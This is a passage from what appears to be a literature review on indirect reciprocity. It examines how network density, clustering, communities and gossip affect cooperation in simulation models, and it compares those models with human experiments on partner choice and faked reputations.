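The density sweep can't show whether sparse links deprive agents of information, even if it is rerun at a lower δ, because the number of links doesn't affect the quality of the information an agent receives. Ada can always ask one of Bo's neighbours, however far away Bo is in the network. That neighbour saw Bo's last act with probability δ, whether Bo has three neighbours or three hundred.

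Neumann (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Contagious Reputation in Large-Scale Small-World Networks*, criticises network models for assuming that everyone knows every reputation, and argues that this hides much of the network's effect. In Neumann's model, agents meet only their neighbours, and news of each encounter starts with the recipient. Each of the recipient's neighbours hears it with probability 0.5, and each neighbour of those who heard then hears it with probability 0.25. Imitation is global, because strategies spread through the whole population according to their average success.

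At the end of an example run with 300 agents, the average agent had a positive or negative opinion of about 65 others. In a population of 20,000, the figure was about 72, or less than 0.4% of the population. The assumption of perfect information is therefore much less accurate for a large network than for a small one.

Neumann used small-world graphs, which become more like Erdős–Rényi graphs as more links are rewired. Cooperative strategies persisted when 10% of links were rewired but began to die out at about 20%. At 10%, however, all twelve strategies, from always helping to always refusing, settled at about the same share, which looks more like weak selection than an advantage for cooperation. Neumann passed average payoffs through an S-shaped function before reproduction, which turned payoffs of 5 and 10 into 0.993 and 0.99995, so strategies that did fairly well reproduced almost equally.

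Changing the number of neighbours had no visible effect on altruism in these small-world graphs. That result may not hold for random graphs, where an agent's neighbours are seldom connected to one another. Neumann also experimented with Erdős–Rényi graphs but left out the results because they were not relevant to the argument about clustering.

The table gives a rough estimate, which is not from Neumann, of how the same gossip would spread on an Erdős–Rényi graph of 300 agents. Each entry is the chance that any particular neighbour of a donor learns what the donor did, assuming that the donor meets a randomly chosen neighbour and does not spread news of its own acts.

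| Mean degree | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 299 (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns by being the recipient | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Learns through gossip | 1% | 5% | 17% | 51% | nearly 100% |
| Learns either way | 26% | 15% | 22% | 53% | nearly 100% |

Information is scarcest at about ten neighbours. With fewer neighbours, agents learn a lot from their own interactions, though this supports direct reciprocity more than reputation. With more neighbours, gossip has enough routes to spread. The earlier calculation for clusters of discriminators assumed that q and k are independent, which is not true under this kind of gossip.

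The same arithmetic can replace the fixed δ in Podder and colleagues' model. Their agents meet partners from the whole population, so a defector rarely exploits its own neighbours, who would have to learn of its acts through gossip. At the standard density of 0.038, they would hear about only 7% of those acts, which is below the δ of 0.1 at which cooperation almost disappeared under all eight rules. Reaching δ = 0.4 would require a mean degree of about 33, or a density of 0.11.

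Combining two models gives only a rough estimate, and more gossip would lower the required degree. Still, the estimate suggests that the density sweep could look very different if gossip travelled along the network's links. Cooperation would probably rise with density at first, as information improved, and local imitation would start to hurt group II only at higher densities.

*Trust based attachment* (Kates-Harbeck and Nowak, 2023) describes the effect of network structure on the spread of reputations as "poorly studied". It calculates how many of a donor's other neighbours would hear about a good deed, on average, if only people who know the donor pass the news on. In a random graph of 300 agents, a donor and a recipient share about 0.05 neighbours on average at mean degree 4, and about 1.3 at mean degree 20. On the sparser graph, a good deed would therefore usually reach none of the donor's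 other neighbours. Research on learning agents has a similar gap. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) points out that this research typically makes reputation either visible to everyone or private to each observer, with little in between.

### Random graphs that limit who can play

Kułakowski and Gawroński (2009), in *To cooperate or to defect?*, compared a complete graph of 1,000 players with an Erdős–Rényi graph of mean degree 100, where only linked players could play each other. Every player had a public reputation between 0 and 1, which moved halfway to 1 when the player cooperated and fell by half when the player defected. Each player also had a fixed level of altruism between −0.5 and 0.5. The probability that a player cooperated was the partner's reputation plus the player's altruism, kept between 0 and 1.

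In the complete graph, players with positive altruism mostly ended up in mutual cooperation, and those with negative altruism in mutual defection. This pattern was "somewhat disrupted" on the random graph, and Kułakowski and Gawroński concluded that the mechanism works best when every player can meet every other player.

The different run lengths weaken this comparison. The paper shows the complete graph after five million games and the random graph after 500,000. Both had about ten games per link, but each player on the random graph had played only a tenth as many games. The paper also reports that the pattern becomes clearer as more games are played, so the shorter run may account for some of the difference.

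More importantly, their players have no payoffs and never copy anyone, so defectors can't spread. The model can show how reputation and altruism reinforce each other, but not whether sparse links protect cooperators. A mean degree of 100 is also far from sparse.

Other simulations have included payoffs, used the same Erdős–Rényi links for play, observation and copying, and varied the density of those links. Cooperation did not consistently rise or fall as links were added. But most of the strategies in these simulations respond to a partner's last act towards someone else instead of a lasting reputation, and changing the density alters who can play, observe and copy all at once. No comparable test across densities appears to exist for the leading eight with play confined to an Erdős–Rényi graph.

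## What do shared acquaintances and separate communities change when mean degree stays the same?

Adding links to a random graph also raises its clustering, so varying the density cannot show which change matters. Researchers can separate the two by rearranging the links while keeping the number per agent fixed. They can create more triangles, in which an agent's neighbours also deal with one another, or divide the population into communities with few links between them. In simulations, triangles generally make cooperation easier to maintain because gossip reaches the people who need it. Communities can keep cooperation high among their own members but leave them unwilling to help outsiders.

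### Who can use a piece of gossip

Suppose Bo refuses to help Ada, and Ada tells Cy. Cy can use this news only if Cy also deals with Bo. Otherwise Cy has no help to withhold, and Bo loses nothing. If play and gossip follow the same links and news travels one step, then Ada, Bo and Cy must form a triangle for the gossip to have any effect. (In the model of Podder and colleagues, agents could question a stranger's neighbours wherever they were, so triangles were unnecessary.)

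Large sparse Erdős–Rényi graphs have hardly any triangles. With mean degree k, the expected number is about k³/6 regardless of population size, or about 11 triangles when k is 4. In such a graph with 300 agents, only about 5% of links belong to a triangle. A ring of 300 agents with four neighbours each has 300 triangles. A complete graph of 300 agents has about 4.5 million, because any three agents form one.

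Letting news travel further has a limited benefit. If Ada tells Cy and Cy tells Dee, Dee can refuse Bo, so a loop of four agents is enough for news about Bo to reach another of Bo's contacts. But the random graph with mean degree 4 has only about 32 such loops.

### Ten agents with four links each

*Clustering drives cooperation on reputation networks, all else fixed* (David-Barrett, 2023) isolated the effect of triangles by simulating all 59 connected graphs in which ten agents have four links each. The graphs' clustering coefficients range from 0 to 70%.

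In each run, one random agent is a cheater and the other nine cooperate with anyone they trust. Everyone starts by trusting everyone. Agents who see a partner defect never trust that partner again. Agents also refuse a partner if enough of the neighbours they still trust regard that partner as a cheater. Two cooperators get 1 each. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 1.6. If both agents defect, each gets 0.

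The cheater does well at first, but the cooperators overtake it as its reputation spreads. David-Barrett ran 1,000 repeats and measured how many interactions the average agent needs before cooperating does better than cheating. This number fell as clustering rose, dropping below 1 on graphs with clustering above 30%. David-Barrett takes this to mean that cheating becomes the worse strategy before the cheater has met all its neighbours.

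The payoffs make this plausible. If every pair of neighbours meets once, the average cooperator earns about 3.6 from other cooperators, minus its share of the losses to the cheater. The cheater has four neighbours and earns 1.5 from each one it meets unwarned. It earns more than the average cooperator if three of them are unwarned but less if only two are, so gossip has to reach only two neighbours in time.

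There are only ten agents, and each is linked to nearly half of the others. Large sparse Erdős–Rényi graphs have clustering at the very bottom of David-Barrett's range, so gossip between neighbours should have little effect in them.

The model also concerns only the maintenance of cooperation. Agents never change type, and a lone cooperator among nine cheaters never catches up, however long the game lasts. Agents also never make mistakes, so a rule that permanently condemns a partner after one defection never condemns a cooperator who defected by accident. False accusations would presumably spread through triangles as efficiently as true ones. David-Barrett notes that in experiments with people, clustering does not necessarily promote cooperation unless participants can form reputations.

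### Asking a mutual acquaintance

In *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Righi and Takács (2018) let two ways of using third-party information compete on an Erdős–Rényi graph. Their standard run had 240 agents and a density of 0.10, for a mean degree of about 24. Every agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour in every period and sometimes copied the neighbour with the highest average payoff.

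Under "connected reciprocity", Ada treats Bo the way Bo last treated a neighbour they share. Under "unconnected reciprocity", she copies Bo's last act towards any of Bo's neighbours, including people she will never meet. The unconnected strategy has more sources to choose from, but the connected one took over more often in most starting mixtures, including many where it began as the rarer of the two.

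Righi and Takács attribute this advantage to who bears the consequences of cheating. If Bo cheats a neighbour he shares with Ada, that neighbour also plays with Ada, so all three have reason to discourage one another from cheating. An outside informant doesn't play with Ada, so Ada's refusal to help Bo creates no such mutual incentive. Still, when half the population began with the unconnected strategy and the connected one was absent, the population reached full cooperation.

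The density of the graph also matters. Two linked agents in this graph share 2.4 neighbours on average, and only about 9% of linked pairs share none. At mean degree 4, about 94% would share none. Agents in this model cooperate with probability one half when they have no information, so at that density connected reciprocity would be little more than random choice.

Direct reciprocity beat both strategies when agents remembered perfectly how each partner had last treated them, but connected reciprocity replaced it once their memory became unreliable.

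Triangles appear to help because people learn about each other's conduct through them. In *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity*, Masuda (2011) studied people who help others after receiving help themselves, without considering anyone's reputation. Having many triangles did little to sustain that kind of cooperation, and larger populations made it harder to sustain.

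In *Evolutionary Reputation Games On Social Networks*, Avin and Dayan-Rosenman (2007) compared networks that all had short paths between agents but differed in clustering. More clustering, meaning more triangles, promoted cooperation, but the population took longer to settle. They describe a trade-off in which agents who can keep track of many others can reach cooperation quickly on a less clustered network, while agents with poorer memories can still reach it on a clustered one, but more slowly.

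Avin and Dayan-Rosenman suggest that this could explain why groups without formal enforcement tend to be tightly knit, while groups whose membership changes quickly tend not to be. Their explanation is speculative, and the effect on speed may depend on the game. In their common-pool game, He and colleagues found the opposite effect, with shortcuts across the network delaying the formation of cooperative clusters when returns were low.

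### Cooperation along links and cooperation with everyone

A network can have strong communities and few triangles. In *Social Network Interventions to Prevent Reciprocity-driven Polarization*, Santos, Santos and colleagues (2021) built such a network from 1,000 agents in eight communities, each a random graph in which every agent had six neighbours. With about 125 agents in a community, its clustering coefficient would be only about 0.03, so triangles can't explain much of the results.

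Each swap connects two communities by taking one link inside each and exchanging the links' ends, so that both links run between the communities. Every pair of communities gets q swaps, and every agent keeps six neighbours throughout. Eight communities form 28 pairs, so with q = 1 about 56 of the 3,000 links, or roughly 2%, run between communities. If links were placed without regard to community, about 87% would.

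Santos and colleagues then measured cooperation in two ways. Local cooperation is the share of acts between linked agents in which one helps the other. Global cooperation is the average share of the population that would help a given agent, whether or not they are linked to that agent.

Suppose ten agents are split into two groups of five. Everyone is linked to everyone in their own group, and one link joins the groups, for a total of 21 links. If agents help only their own group, 40 of the 42 possible acts along links are helpful, so local cooperation is 95%. But each agent would get help from only four of the nine others, so global cooperation is 44%. The table also shows this calculation for the larger network, using its numbers of agents and links.

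| Population | Whom agents help | Local cooperation | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 5, one link between them | Own group | 95% | 44% |
| Eight communities of 125, q = 1 | Own community | 98% | 12% |
| Either | Everyone | 100% | 100% |

In the simulations, cooperation had a benefit of b = 5 and a cost of c = 1, and agents could play with, copy and exchange opinions with their neighbours. Under stern judging, when few links crossed between communities, cooperation was high within communities but low overall. Overall cooperation recovered as the number of cross-links rose. Image scoring and simple standing produced less cooperation within communities than stern judging did, but needed fewer cross-links to reach high cooperation overall.

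The divided population would look successful in a study that recorded only interactions between linked agents. While q is low, almost no agents deal with outsiders, so their unwillingness to help outsiders does very little harm. It does more harm when agents from different communities need to work together.

### Why stern judging divides communities

Santos and colleagues attribute the division to communities that adopt opposing strategies, and note that how agents respond to "good" and "bad" reputations is a convention. Besides the usual strategies, their model includes a paradoxical discriminator, who helps agents with a bad reputation and refuses to help those with a good one.

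Stern judging can sustain cooperation even in a community that has swapped the two labels, so that everyone is "bad" and everyone helps the bad. A donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad, and so continues to receive help. A defector who refuses to help a bad recipient becomes good, and the others stop helping the defector.

Stern judging is the only one of the four judging rules that stays the same when "good" and "bad" are swapped. Under image scoring or simple standing, an agent who helps a bad recipient becomes good, so paradoxical discriminators would stop helping one another. Under shunning, a defector who refuses a bad recipient stays bad, and paradoxical discriminators would keep helping it. This symmetry probably explains much of why group bias is so strong under stern judging. Two communities can each cooperate internally under opposite conventions but refuse each other, because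 each treats the other's label as a reason not to help.

A shared convention does not rule out a split either. Hilbe and colleagues found that a well-mixed population of stern judges could divide into two camps after a single disagreement. Separate communities make it easy for such a disagreement to persist, because most of the opinions an agent hears come from its own community.

Cross-links could help in several ways. At q = 1, the average agent has only about 0.1 neighbours outside its community, so refusing outsiders hardly lowers its payoff, and it seldom has an outsider to copy or listen to. Adding cross-links increases all of these contacts at once, so the simulations do not show whether communities need to trade with one another, share opinions or imitate one another.

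Research on groups without an explicit network suggests that shared information may matter most. In a 2023 model by Kessinger and colleagues, agents respond to reputations and ignore group membership, and information spreads either publicly or only within groups. According to the summary in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), cooperation depends on how often groups interact and can collapse if information stays within them. Members of different groups then meet without knowing each other's records, which is a different problem from holding hostile opinions of each other.

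*Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks* (2025) found a similar problem when gossip spread only through local interactions. In a trust game, one agent gives resources to another, who may return a share. Cooperators did badly because they could not identify defectors. Gossip increased the total amount of resources but was also more likely to promote defection. Local gossip can therefore fail even without separate communities if it does not reach the people who need it.

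### Groups that reputation creates

Communities can also form because of how agents use reputations. In Gross and De Dreu's *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization* (2019), agents start without groups. They meet at random, with no network limiting whom they play with, and can consult the whole population.

Each agent has a relationship with every other agent, on a scale from −1 to 1. Mutual cooperation improves it by 0.3, and a partner's defection worsens it by 0.3. To decide how to treat Bo, Ada multiplies her relationship with each agent by that agent's opinion of Bo and adds up the results. The higher the total, the more likely she is to cooperate.

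Suppose Ada has never met Bo. Her relationship with Cy is 0.6, and Cy's opinion of Bo is −0.5. Ada likes Cy, so Cy's dislike counts against Bo. Multiplying the two values gives −0.3, which leaves only an 18% chance that Ada cooperates with Bo. Now suppose Dee's opinion of Bo is also −0.5, but Ada's relationship with Dee is −0.6. Ada dislikes Dee, so Dee's opinion counts in Bo's favor and adds 0.3. The two contributions cancel out, and Ada has a 50% chance of cooperating.

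Gross and De Dreu call agents who reason this way Heider agents, after the psychologist Fritz Heider. They compare Heider agents with friend-focused agents, who listen only to people they like. If Ada were friend-focused, she would ignore Dee, and her chance of cooperating would stay at 18%.

Populations made up only of Heider agents ended as two hostile groups in 93% of simulations and as one large group in the rest. Friend-focused agents formed many small communities whose members cooperated with each other and refused to cooperate with anyone else. Adding a few Heider agents to a friend-focused population merged many of these communities into larger ones, which raised cooperation but also polarised the population.

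When agents could also adopt one another's strategies, and unconditional defectors could enter, groups kept forming and breaking up. Friend-focused agents first built small communities that kept defectors out. Heider agents then spread and joined the communities together. This let defectors in, because Heider agents see a defector as a friend when their enemies dislike that defector. Defection spread, the groups dissolved, and friend-focused agents eventually began building communities again.

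Heider agents could not survive against defectors without friend-focused agents. Friend-focused agents could survive on their own, but their communities were so small that cooperation across the population was very low.

More information increased cooperation but made it less stable. In some populations of 100, Gross and De Dreu let each individual remember only its 33 or 66 strongest relationships. The cycle of defection, community building and polarisation occurred 6 times per thousand generations when individuals remembered 33 relationships, 19 times when they remembered 66 and 24 times when they had perfect memory.

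The judging rule can also determine how many hostile groups form. Suppose Ada thinks both Bo and Cy are bad, and Bo refuses to help Cy. Under stern judging, Bo becomes good to Ada, so enemies of enemies become friends and the population can hold at most two camps. Under the leading-eight rule called "judging", a bad agent who refuses to help another bad agent stays bad. Ada can then remain hostile to both, and many factions can coexist. *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (2025) analyses these factions on complete graphs, where errors of judgment make them merge, split and exchange members. One giant faction tends to coexist with several smaller ones.

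So a fully connected population can still divide. These results also make real networks harder to interpret. If people in a tightly knit group cooperate, the group may have helped them do so, or they may have formed the group by refusing to cooperate with anyone else.

A later paper, *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2024), suggests that agents can avoid the cycle. Its model varied how much agents relied on their own experience and on others' opinions. Relying mainly on private information reduced polarisation and invasions by defectors but also limited cooperation. Populations became both stable and highly cooperative only when agents used the friend-focused heuristics and followed either their own past experience or the advice of friends.

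### Strong and weak links

Mean degree counts every link equally, but people deal with some neighbours far more than others. Suppose Ada has four neighbours and has 70% of her dealings with Bo and 10% with each of the others. The chance that two of her dealings, picked at random, are with the same neighbour is 52%, compared with 25% if she dealt with all four equally often. It would be 50% if she had two neighbours and dealt with them equally often, so by this measure she has about two neighbours.

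Such differences can strongly affect cooperation even without reputation. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) compared equally weighted links with links whose weights fell as agents' degrees rose, using nearly 30,000 artificial networks of 100 agents each. The unequal weights increased the share of networks that favour cooperation from 42% to 76% without adding or removing links.

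Unequal weights can help cooperation even when offspring replace a random neighbour, the update rule under which Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection never favours cooperation. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026) shows that they can do this by protecting the first cooperator. Any network of at least six agents with a path that visits all of them can be given weights that bring the required b/c close to 1.

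A complete graph always has a path that visits every agent exactly once, but a sparse random graph usually does not. No such path exists if any agent has no links, or if more than two agents have only one link, because an agent with one link can only be at an end of the path.

*Indirect Reciprocity Enhances Collective Cooperation on Weighted Networks* adds reputation to a model in which neighbours interact repeatedly. Stronger interactions considerably lowered the benefit-to-cost ratio that direct reciprocity needs. Indirect reciprocity won when six kinds of reciprocity competed, but in Righi and Takács's simulations direct reciprocity usually won if memory was perfect. The models update reputations differently, and nobody has tested which difference between the models reverses the ranking.

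### A separate reputation on every link

If Bo treats Ada well and Cy badly, a single reputation for Bo would mislead one of them. Du, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes*, therefore gave each agent a separate opinion of every neighbour and let it cooperate with some neighbours while defecting against others. Ada's direct opinion of Bo depends on how Bo has treated her. Her indirect opinion is the average of their common neighbours' opinions of Bo.

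In simulations with 500 agents, direct opinions supported cooperation better than indirect ones, and a mixture fell in between. The difference was largest when the temptation to defect was high. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to speed, since Ada notices at once when Bo stops cooperating with her, but the views of common neighbours reach her more slowly. Gossip may also be less informative in a model where Bo can treat each neighbour differently.

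However, these agents use reputation to decide whom to copy, not whom to help. Each agent copies from the neighbour it thinks most highly of, with a probability that depends on their payoffs. The comparison therefore shows which opinions are better for choosing a role model. The ranking might be different among discriminators, who refuse to help recipients with bad reputations.

Du and colleagues also varied the share of triangles that are "filled", meaning that the third agent's behaviour affects the game between the other two. Increasing this share raised the number of fully cooperative groups of three when the temptation in the affected games was 0.5, and lowered it when the temptation was 1.5. Du and colleagues attribute this to triangles amplifying both good and bad reputations.

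The games could explain much of the effect. In the main set-up, neighbours in an unfilled triangle play a Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation of 1.2. If the triangle is filled and the third agent treats both neighbours alike, the temptation becomes 0.5 or 1.5. Filling triangles therefore makes cooperation easier in more of the games when the temptation falls to 0.5, and harder when it rises to 1.5, without changing the number of shared acquaintances.

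## Do people cooperate as these models predict?

People take records into account. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024), a correlational study, found that participants cooperated more with people in good standing and tended to exploit those in bad standing. But a sparse fixed network alone has rarely been enough to make people cooperate. The highest cooperation rates come mostly from experiments in which people can drop a partner and find another, an option most of the models above leave out.

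### People on fixed networks

In the models, cooperative clusters survive largely because agents copy successful neighbours, which people seem to do much less. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) review several experiments in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*. Kirchkamp and Nagel found no evidence that participants copied their most successful neighbour, and playing only with neighbours sometimes lowered cooperation. Cassar found more cooperation on clustered networks than on random ones, and the least on small-world networks. Experiments with very large networks found no effect of structure.

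Takács and colleagues suggest several reasons why people don't behave as the models predict. The benefit of cooperation in experiments is often small relative to its cost, and the first cooperators may be too few or badly placed in the network. People may also learn from one another that free-riding is profitable. Many people cooperate only if enough of their neighbours do, whatever the payoffs.

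That last habit can undermine cooperation on any fixed network, because in most of these experiments a participant must treat all neighbours alike. Suppose Ada has four neighbours and only Bo defects. If Ada responds to Bo by defecting, she also defects against the three who cooperated with her. Each of them now sees one more defector and may respond in the same way, so defection can spread even though nobody has copied a richer neighbour.

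### The largest experiment

In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (2018), Melamed, Harrell and Simpson varied the network, the freedom to change partners and the available records in one experiment. Participants played online in groups of about 25 for 16 rounds. Each participant started with 1,000 units, worth $1. Cooperating with a partner cost 50 units and gave the partner 100, so b/c was 2, whereas the b/c > k rule would require more than 4 on these networks.

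Participants began with four partners on average, on either an Erdős–Rényi graph or a more clustered network. The links were fixed in some groups, while in others participants could cut links and form new ones. Some participants made one choice for all their partners, and others chose separately for each.

In the three reputation settings, people looking for new partners saw no records, the average past cooperation of their partners' partners (local reputation), or that of any possible partner (global reputation).

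The total of 2,675 participants almost certainly counts people once per game. Northwestern University's *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* reports 1,979 participants for the 16 main conditions, but Crane (2018), in *Want people to work together?*, reports 810 people, some of whom played several games.

Tsvetkova (2021), in *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, reports cooperation above 95% in the main conditions where links could change, on both random and clustered networks and under every reputation setting. When links were fixed, cooperation was higher on clustered networks than on random ones, and it matched the level of changeable networks when participants chose separately for each partner whether to cooperate.

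People used records to choose new partners, but the records did not raise cooperation. In the main conditions, cooperation was already so close to 100% that records could hardly have raised it. The supplementary conditions are a better test because people could change links less often and cooperation was further below 100%. Melamed and colleagues found no effect of reputation there either.

The random networks were too small to resemble a large sparse graph. In a random network of 25 people with a mean degree of 4, any two people are linked with probability 4/24, or 0.167, which is also the expected clustering coefficient. About 48% of links in such a network belong to a triangle, compared with 5% in a network of 300 agents with the same mean degree. The clustered networks had a coefficient of 0.42, so the experiment compared networks with some shared acquaintances to networks with many.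 Melamed and colleagues attribute the advantage of clustering to conditional cooperators protecting one another from exploitation, a mechanism that does not require the kind of gossip in David-Barrett's model.

### What people knew without reputations

Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018), in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*, object that the "no reputation" groups did have reputations. In each round with changeable links, participants played, cut links, proposed new links, and then accepted or rejected proposals. The reputation setting affected only what they saw in the last two steps. While playing and cutting links, everyone knew each partner's last action.

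In an experiment published in 2015, Cuesta and colleagues had removed even that information. The 243 participants played 25 rounds in groups of 17 to 25. Each began with four neighbours on a ring and could then cut links and propose new ones. A cooperator earned 7 points for each cooperating neighbour and a defector earned 10. Depending on the condition, participants saw the last one, three or five actions of everyone in the group, or none. Those who saw none knew how many of their neighbours had cooperated, but not which ones.

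| Past actions shown | Cooperation | Share of possible links in use at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fell from about 50% to about 20% | About 85% |
| One | About 50% | About 60% |
| Three or five | About 60% | About 60% |

Without records, people could not tell which neighbours to drop, so the freedom to change links did not protect cooperators. The payoffs also gave them little reason to be selective. Tsvetkova points out that a cooperator in this game loses nothing by being linked to a defector. In the game Melamed and colleagues used, a cooperator loses 50 units a round from such a link.

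The objection is right that the 2018 experiment does not show cooperation arising without information about past behaviour. But the dispute is partly about what counts as reputation. If Bo must treat everyone alike, his last action shows Ada how he treated both her and others. If he chooses separately for each partner, Ada presumably learns only how he treated her, which is the information that direct reciprocity needs. Cooperation was above 95% in the conditions with separate choices too.

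Both experiments fit a narrower conclusion, that people need to know how their current partners behave. Once they know this and can leave those partners, longer records or records of strangers may add little. In the 2015 experiment, a record of one past action raised final cooperation by about 30 percentage points, adding two more actions raised it by about another 10, and adding a further two made no measurable difference.

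### Making everyone's record visible

An experiment by Gallo and Yan fits this conclusion less well. According to PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* (2015), they recruited 364 people online, who first formed links with one another and then decided whether to pay for something that benefited all their neighbours. In the baseline condition, participants saw the last five actions of their direct neighbours. In other conditions, they could see everyone's last five actions, a map of everyone's links, or both.

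Cooperation stayed at about 30% when people saw only their neighbours' records and at 50–60% when they saw everyone's, according to figures in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016). Public records also made the network denser and more clustered. A map of the network on its own had little effect on cooperation.

When people had both the map and public records, the most cooperative formed their own community. They cut links to less cooperative people and refused their offers to reconnect. An interaction inside this community was worth 23% more than one outside it. The map therefore changed who benefited from cooperation more than it changed how much people cooperated.

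Two studies, one by Gallo and Yan and one by Melamed and colleagues, let people see how their current partners behaved and varied what they knew about possible new partners. Only Gallo and Yan found that knowing more about possible new partners raised cooperation. One likely reason is that cooperation in their baseline was low enough for this information to make a difference. Nobody appears to have tested why the two baselines were so far apart.

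### An experiment in which reputation did not help

Corten and colleagues tested a model by Raub and Weesie in which people cooperate with a partner until they learn that the partner has defected, and then defect against that partner forever. Their game was equivalent to a donation game with b = 40 and c = 20, with 20 points added to each player's payoff. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability β. If everyone sees every encounter, a defector profits for one round and then meets only defection, so cooperating pays when

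β > c/b.

This condition has the same form as q > c/b, but the chance of another round (β) replaces the chance of being recognised (q). Here it requires β to be above 0.5.

If people see only their own encounters, a defector can go on exploiting those it has not yet met. Let π be the chance that two particular people meet in a given round. Cooperating then pays when

β > c / [b − (1 − π)(b − c)].

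In groups of six where everyone meets two others per round, π is 0.4 and β must be above about 0.71. The model therefore predicts more cooperation when everyone sees everything.

The experiment had 156 participants in 26 groups of six. In each of 40 rounds, everyone played with two randomly chosen members of their group and chose separately for each. In half the groups, participants saw only their own results, while in the other half they saw everyone's. Cooperation was slightly lower with full information at one university and slightly higher at another. Neither difference was statistically significant, and together they almost cancelled out. People were also no more cooperative in their first encounters with full information, although the model predicts they would be.

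Corten and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have had too much information to process, or public information may have made mistakes more damaging. If Bo defects against Cy by accident, he loses one partner when only Cy knows, but could lose all five when the whole group knows. Public information would then make some groups very cooperative and others very uncooperative, without changing the average. Corten and colleagues report mild support for this second explanation in the second set of groups and none in the first, although the labels for the two conditions in their printed table are reversed from those in the text.

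A simpler explanation may be that the groups were small. Any two people met about 16 times in 40 rounds, and about 92% of pairs had met by the end of round five. People soon knew from experience how everyone treated them, so they learned little from other people's results.

By contrast, in one of the experiments that Tsvetkova reanalysed, 16 people met in random pairs for 14 rounds, so any two met about once on average. She cites this and other experiments with random pairs as evidence that reputation promotes cooperation. These experiments are also the closest human equivalent of the well-mixed models.

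The table shows how much participants already knew before the experimenters gave them additional records.

| Experiment | What participants already knew | What the additional records showed | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuesta and colleagues, 2015 | How many neighbours cooperated | Each person's last action | From about 20% to about 50% |
| Gallo and Yan | Neighbours' last five actions | Everyone's last five actions | From about 30% to 50–60% |
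| Melamed and colleagues | Partners' last actions | Past cooperation of possible new partners | None |
| Corten and colleagues | All results of their own games | Results of everyone else's games | No clear effect |

Corten and colleagues cannot rule out a small effect. In an earlier test of the same model, Rapoport and colleagues found about 19 percentage points more cooperation with shared information. Corten and colleagues calculated that they had enough groups to detect an effect of that size, but they could have missed a much smaller one.

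Reputation can also fail to support cooperation among people who keep changing partners. In *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (2020), participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma with reshuffled partners and had no public information. The reputation systems did not raise cooperation over time, possibly because cooperation collapsed before people could build useful reputations.

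### Choosing partners

With the payoffs that Melamed and colleagues used, Bo gets 100 units instead of 50 if he defects while Ada cooperates. If Ada then cuts the link, he loses the 50 units a round he would have earned from mutual cooperation. One round without a replacement for Ada cancels the extra 50 units, and a second leaves him worse off.

On a fixed network, Ada can impose the same loss on Bo if she can choose separately for each partner and defect against Bo alone. If she must treat all her partners alike, she can punish Bo only by hurting the others too. This would explain why separate choices raised cooperation on fixed networks to the level seen on changeable ones. Much of the benefit of choosing partners may come from being able to respond to one defector without harming anyone else.

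But separate choices do not always lead to high cooperation. Corten and colleagues also let people choose separately, with the same b/c of 2, yet average cooperation in rounds 30 to 35 was between 28% and 51%, depending on the condition and the university. Their participants met a different pair of people from round to round, whereas partners on a fixed network meet every round, so a defector may have expected a slower response.

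When people choose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbor, a fixed network effectively becomes a collection of independent two-person games, as Antonioni and colleagues point out. High cooperation in those games is evidence for direct reciprocity, but it does not show that the sparse network helped.

Choosing partners also lets cooperators find one another without anyone changing strategy. In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (2011), participants tended to break links with defectors, which produced clusters of mostly cooperators. On the fixed graphs used in most simulations, such a cluster can grow only if agents outside it start to cooperate.

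If an experiment starts from an Erdős–Rényi graph but lets people choose their partners, the links soon stop being random, so the experiment no longer tests that kind of graph.

The freedom to change partners affects some people's cooperation more than others'. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (2017) compared prosocial people with egoists over 12 rounds. Changeable links raised cooperation among prosocial people. Among egoists, the increase was statistically significant only when those in mixed groups with changeable links were compared with those in fixed, all-egoist groups. Corten and colleagues also cite an experiment in which changeable links raised cooperation only when people could change partners often.

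### Faked reputations

When people choose partners based on past cooperation, others have a reason to falsify their records. Antonioni and colleagues tested this with 140 students in groups of 20, using the same payoffs as the 2015 experiment by Cuesta and colleagues. Everyone started with four neighbours and could cut and form links over 30 rounds. For each neighbour and possible partner, they saw a score from 0 to 5 showing how many times that person had cooperated in the last five rounds. In some groups, participants could raise their displayed score by paying 4 points per round for each extra point of reputation.

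Faked scores did not noticeably change the overall rate of cooperation, which began at about 60% and ended at about 50% with or without them. About 60% of participants rarely or never bought reputation. The rest bought at least half a point per round on average, cooperated less and earned more, even after paying for their scores. These cheaters usually displayed a score of about 3, which was enough to keep neighbours from cutting links to them.

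A rough calculation suggests that faking a score becomes more profitable as people gain partners. To raise a true score by one point, a participant must cooperate in one more round out of five. In each of those rounds, they earn 7 points instead of 10 from each cooperating neighbour. With n cooperating neighbours, they lose an average of 3n/5 points per round, while buying the same score costs 4, so buying is cheaper when n is 7 or more. A person with four neighbours would do better earning the score honestly, unless they faked it only in selected rounds.

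Cheaters earned about as much as the average participant did in groups where nobody could fake a score, so honest participants bore most of the losses. Inequality rose as a result. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and 1 if one person earns everything, was 0.271 with true scores and 0.370 when people could fake them.

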